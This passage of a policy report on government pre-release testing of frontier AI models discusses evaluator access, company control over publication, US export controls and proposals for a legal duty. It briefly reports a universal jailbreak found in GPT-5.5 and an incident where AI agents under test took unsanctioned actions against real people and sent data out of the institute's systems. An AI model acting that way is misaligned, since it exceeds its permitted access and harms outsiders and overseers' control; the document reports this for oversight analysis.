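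That spring, UK AISI tested the capabilities and safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately. It warned that its capability results did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get from the model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in the safeguards test, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied.

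### Who decides what the public reads

Companies have considerable control over what outside evaluators publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI requires non-disclosure agreements for pre-release testing, and evaluators need its approval to publish findings from that period. They can publish without approval if they repeat their tests on the released model. OpenAI also writes a summary of their findings, asks them to check the facts, and has the final say over what goes into the system card, the report it publishes with the model. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a review in which the company may remove passages.

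Google DeepMind keeps even more control over the process. It pays outside evaluators, whom it does not name, and lets them choose their own methods. They give the company their analyses and raw data, and its staff then rate how harmful the model's answers were and write the report.

Some of this is justified, because a detailed account of a jailbreak, published before the company has fixed it, would give attackers instructions. But readers cannot tell whether a company removed a passage because it was dangerous or embarrassing. Approval is not always hard to get, since METR published its full report on GPT-5.

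These terms apply to outside evaluators in general, and the government institutes seem to have more freedom. They published their own reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and UK AISI's finding of a jailbreak in GPT-5.5 was unflattering to OpenAI. It is not publicly known whether the companies reviewed those reports first, or what they could have removed. The institutes also withhold some results, as UK AISI did with biology. In every case, the public read the institutes' findings after the model's release, when it was too late for outsiders to object to the release.

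### Leaks, theft and staff time

Companies have serious reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to infer its size and parts of its design. An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model, or leak what it learned about weaknesses in the filters. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Company staff also have to set up and supervise the access, often in the busy weeks before a launch.

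Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks. Testers can work through an interface that leaves the weights on the company's servers, using temporary accounts that give access only to what they need and record what they do. Testers can read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises. A single contact person and standard terms would save staff time. Charnock and colleagues conclude that Level 2 is "clearly within reach" for today's companies. They are more cautious about cryptographic tools that would let outsiders analyse a model without seeing its secrets, because these are still too slow and awkward for wide use.

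*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, reaches similar conclusions. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts, including people from AI companies. The paper matches six types of access against seven security risks, from theft of the model to accounts that stay open after a test ends, so that a company can choose protections for each type instead of refusing access. It covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, so it applies to government institutes only by analogy.

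An incident at UK AISI in the summer of 2026 gave companies a stronger reason for caution. The institute tests models' hacking ability with some filters off and access to the open internet, to find out what they could really do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes AI agents under test taking "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". One of the models was Anthropic's Mythos 5. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks, but none is a model acting on its own initiative. By October the institute had tightened its security and acknowledged that more work remained. Cutting the test systems off from the internet would reduce the danger but make the tests less realistic.

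Fears of theft and leaks are a good argument against careless white-box access, but a weaker one against helpful-only models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have already given the institutes. They hardly apply to giving testers a third or fourth week with access they already have. More time would take up company staff hours and perhaps delay the launch. A company that shares a model a month early may also change it a good deal before release. Testers would then need both an early checkpoint, to have time for the slow work, and the final one, to check that their results still hold.

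## Who decides whether the institutes get access, and would a legal duty change that?

For about three years, the companies largely decided whether an institute got access to a model before release. In 2026 the US government took over part of that decision. It first sought more access for its own testers, and by September it was asking companies to keep new models from the British until Americans had tested them.

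### The agreements of May and the order of June

On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the US centre, then called CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the centre since 2024, renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation ahead of guardrails.

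The new agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and research their capabilities and security. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers "may" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, wording that leaves the choice to the company. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters that the details later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, which made the terms harder to check.

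On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a second route to early access. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

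The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could give the government two days and still be within the framework. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it. The tests cover hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control, which the institutes also study. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and the order requires them only to consult the Commerce Department, where the US centre sits.

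The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It also points out that the order contains no criteria for a trusted partner. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the AI companies.

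### Voluntary, with export controls in the background

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw them and could not restore public access until July. The department used rules written to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, under which giving a foreign national access can count as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the rules fit the case badly, because a user who might one day get a dangerous answer from a model has only potential access, which the department had previously said does not count as release. Commerce could have tried to add the models themselves to its list of controlled items, but in 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

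OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, and said it did so at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. Later that month CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration had begun to choose which organisations could use new models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

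The administration finished the voluntary framework by its early August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials discussed it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia on 4 August, and *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details. The framework was still secret in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

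Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, meaning that companies need the government's permission in practice though no law requires it. He had argued this at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created a licence. But the government now sets the standard, influences who gets a model early, and has held back public releases. After June, every company also knew what could happen to a model the government disliked, so a request to delay a launch was hard to refuse.

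The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already made the argument in June, describing the order as an involuntary approval system. The evidence is strongest for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI said why it limited the launch. The evidence of a general system is weaker, since the public knows of only two cases in which the government held models back, and one involved a company the administration was already fighting in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the feud with Anthropic mattered more than the danger of the models. If so, the June action was closer to retaliation than to licensing, and it would not reassure a company deciding whether to cooperate.

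### Mythos 5.1 and the British

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved members of Project Glasswing, the industry group it had formed around the first Mythos model. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given UK AISI the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. The government avoided criticising Anthropic, and a spokesperson said UK AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

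The Financial Times called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, which is hard to reconcile with two earlier releases of major models. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 without the institute testing it, according to Politico, and Google has said that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release. The claim is more plausible if it means that this was the first time a company that had regularly shared its best models deliberately held one back.

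A possible reason emerged three weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

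The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House. The official said Washington wanted American systems to be secure before companies shared the models with allies. Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, quotes the same official's blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. In its launch announcement, the company had said it was working with the US government to widen access to "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible".

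The official also said that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra to UK AISI before release only weeks earlier, which is consistent with that policy if American testers saw the model first. UK AISI can still test models before release under a US-first rule, but it has to wait for the Americans, and it may get no access before launch if a company allows only a week or two for testing. The request fits the Bletchley statement, which gave governments a role in testing models "developed within their countries", better than Sunak's description of a joint effort.

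It is less clear how many models UK AISI missed. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to the subheading of *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. But the article itself describes only the White House's request, and neither company had confirmed anything to Kelly. Mythos 5.1 is therefore the only clear case, and UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, has acknowledged it.

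On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give UK AISI early access without upsetting the White House, though Trump's representatives and the companies had not responded to questions. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) credits private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The reversal allows the companies to share but doesn't oblige them to, and the White House could make the same request again.

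### How independent is the American tester?

If American testers go first, it matters who they are and whom they answer to. The US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", partly because UK AISI has more capacity overall. The NSA has far greater resources than either institute, but its benchmarks for these models are classified.

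The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job in April after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company and moved across the country to take the post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

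By August the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. It had published its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. Now a company could give the centre a month's access to a model, and the public might not learn the result or even that the test had happened.

Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office had asked companies to hold models back from the British. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. Two former officials told the Associated Press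 in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry, or use them against a company out of favour. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, both of which would help a body with $10 million and no permanent leader. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for the centre. The centre could become both more powerful and less independent. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but with nothing published, outsiders would be unlikely to notice. The centre also lacks permanent legal standing. As of May, some lawmakers had drafted bills to provide it, but Congress had passed none.

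UK AISI is part of a ministry, so it is not independent of government either. But it has kept publishing findings that embarrass the companies it relies on, including its account of the summer's incident with AI agents.

### The case for a legal duty

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 report by saying that an institute which relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent safety testing mandatory. A law could specify which models count, which version testers receive, how long they have and what they may publish, all of which the voluntary promises left vague. It would also protect a company that cooperates from losing time to a rival that refuses.

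Labour promised binding rules in 2023, while in opposition, and again in the manifesto on which it won the 2024 election. More than two years later, UK AISI's access still depended on the companies' consent. In October 2026 Narayan was preparing to say that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, but the Telegraph expected him to announce narrower measures. According to Butcher, these would require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to report security breaches involving AI. Such a rule would not require an AI developer to hand over a model.

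A British duty would probably work best against a company that preferred not to cooperate. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and few companies would give up that market to avoid a few weeks of tests. But such a duty would not have covered Anthropic's initial release of Mythos 5.1, which was offered only to American organisations. If the US government used export controls to forbid sharing a model with UK AISI, the company could obey both governments only by not selling the model in Britain. A duty in American law would secure access for American testers, but it would help UK AISI only if Congress also provided for sharing with allies.

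### What European law requires

The European Union has gone further than either country, although its best-known terms on outside testing are not law. They appear in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their riskiest models. They do not need an independent evaluator if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. The evaluator does not have to be a government body.

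No company has to sign the code, and Meta refused. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but does not say that outsiders must do it. Signing the code is one way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign must show it by other means. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking these duties. It can also demand access to a model to check compliance or investigate a serious risk. Neither institute has such a legal right of access, but even the Commission's right does not guarantee testers time with every model before launch.

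Other European bodies still have to negotiate. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not yet have Mythos 5.1. ENISA does not enforce the Act's rules on these models, so its wait did not test the Commission's powers.

### The case for caution

The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, worries that regulatory powers would cost UK AISI its status as a trusted partner. OpenAI and Anthropic could have refused much of the access they gave UK AISI in 2025. If UK AISI could fine them or block a launch, the companies' lawyers might reduce cooperation to what the law required. This is a serious objection to turning UK AISI into a regulator, but a weaker one to a duty of access, because Parliament could require companies to provide models and give a different body the power to punish them.

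If several governments each imposed their own legal duty, developers could also face more work. Nick Clegg made this complaint for Meta in 2024, and it is stronger now that American, British and European testers all want time with the same model in the weeks before launch. Governments could reduce this work by accepting each other's results, or by testing together as the two institutes did in 2024. That would require the US centre to share findings it no longer publishes.

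Some opponents distrust any government power to stop a model. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that such a power becomes a political tool, and that companies can share models voluntarily without a new law. He wrote this in May, and the treatment of Anthropic a month later supports his first point but weakens the second, because the government found a way to stop a release without a licensing law, and so without the limits such a law could contain. Conner's remedy is for Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but only with public disclosure, court review and the possibility of a congressional override. Anthropic, too, has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the June order already provides a government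 benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute doubts that Britain can rely on access at all. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may come to see foreign institutes that depend on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal suggests that he may have been too pessimistic about the short term, since Narayan, a British minister, reportedly persuaded the White House to change its position within about three weeks. But Narayan did this by lobbying, and a British statute would have given him little more bargaining power unless the government was prepared to keep American models out of the country.
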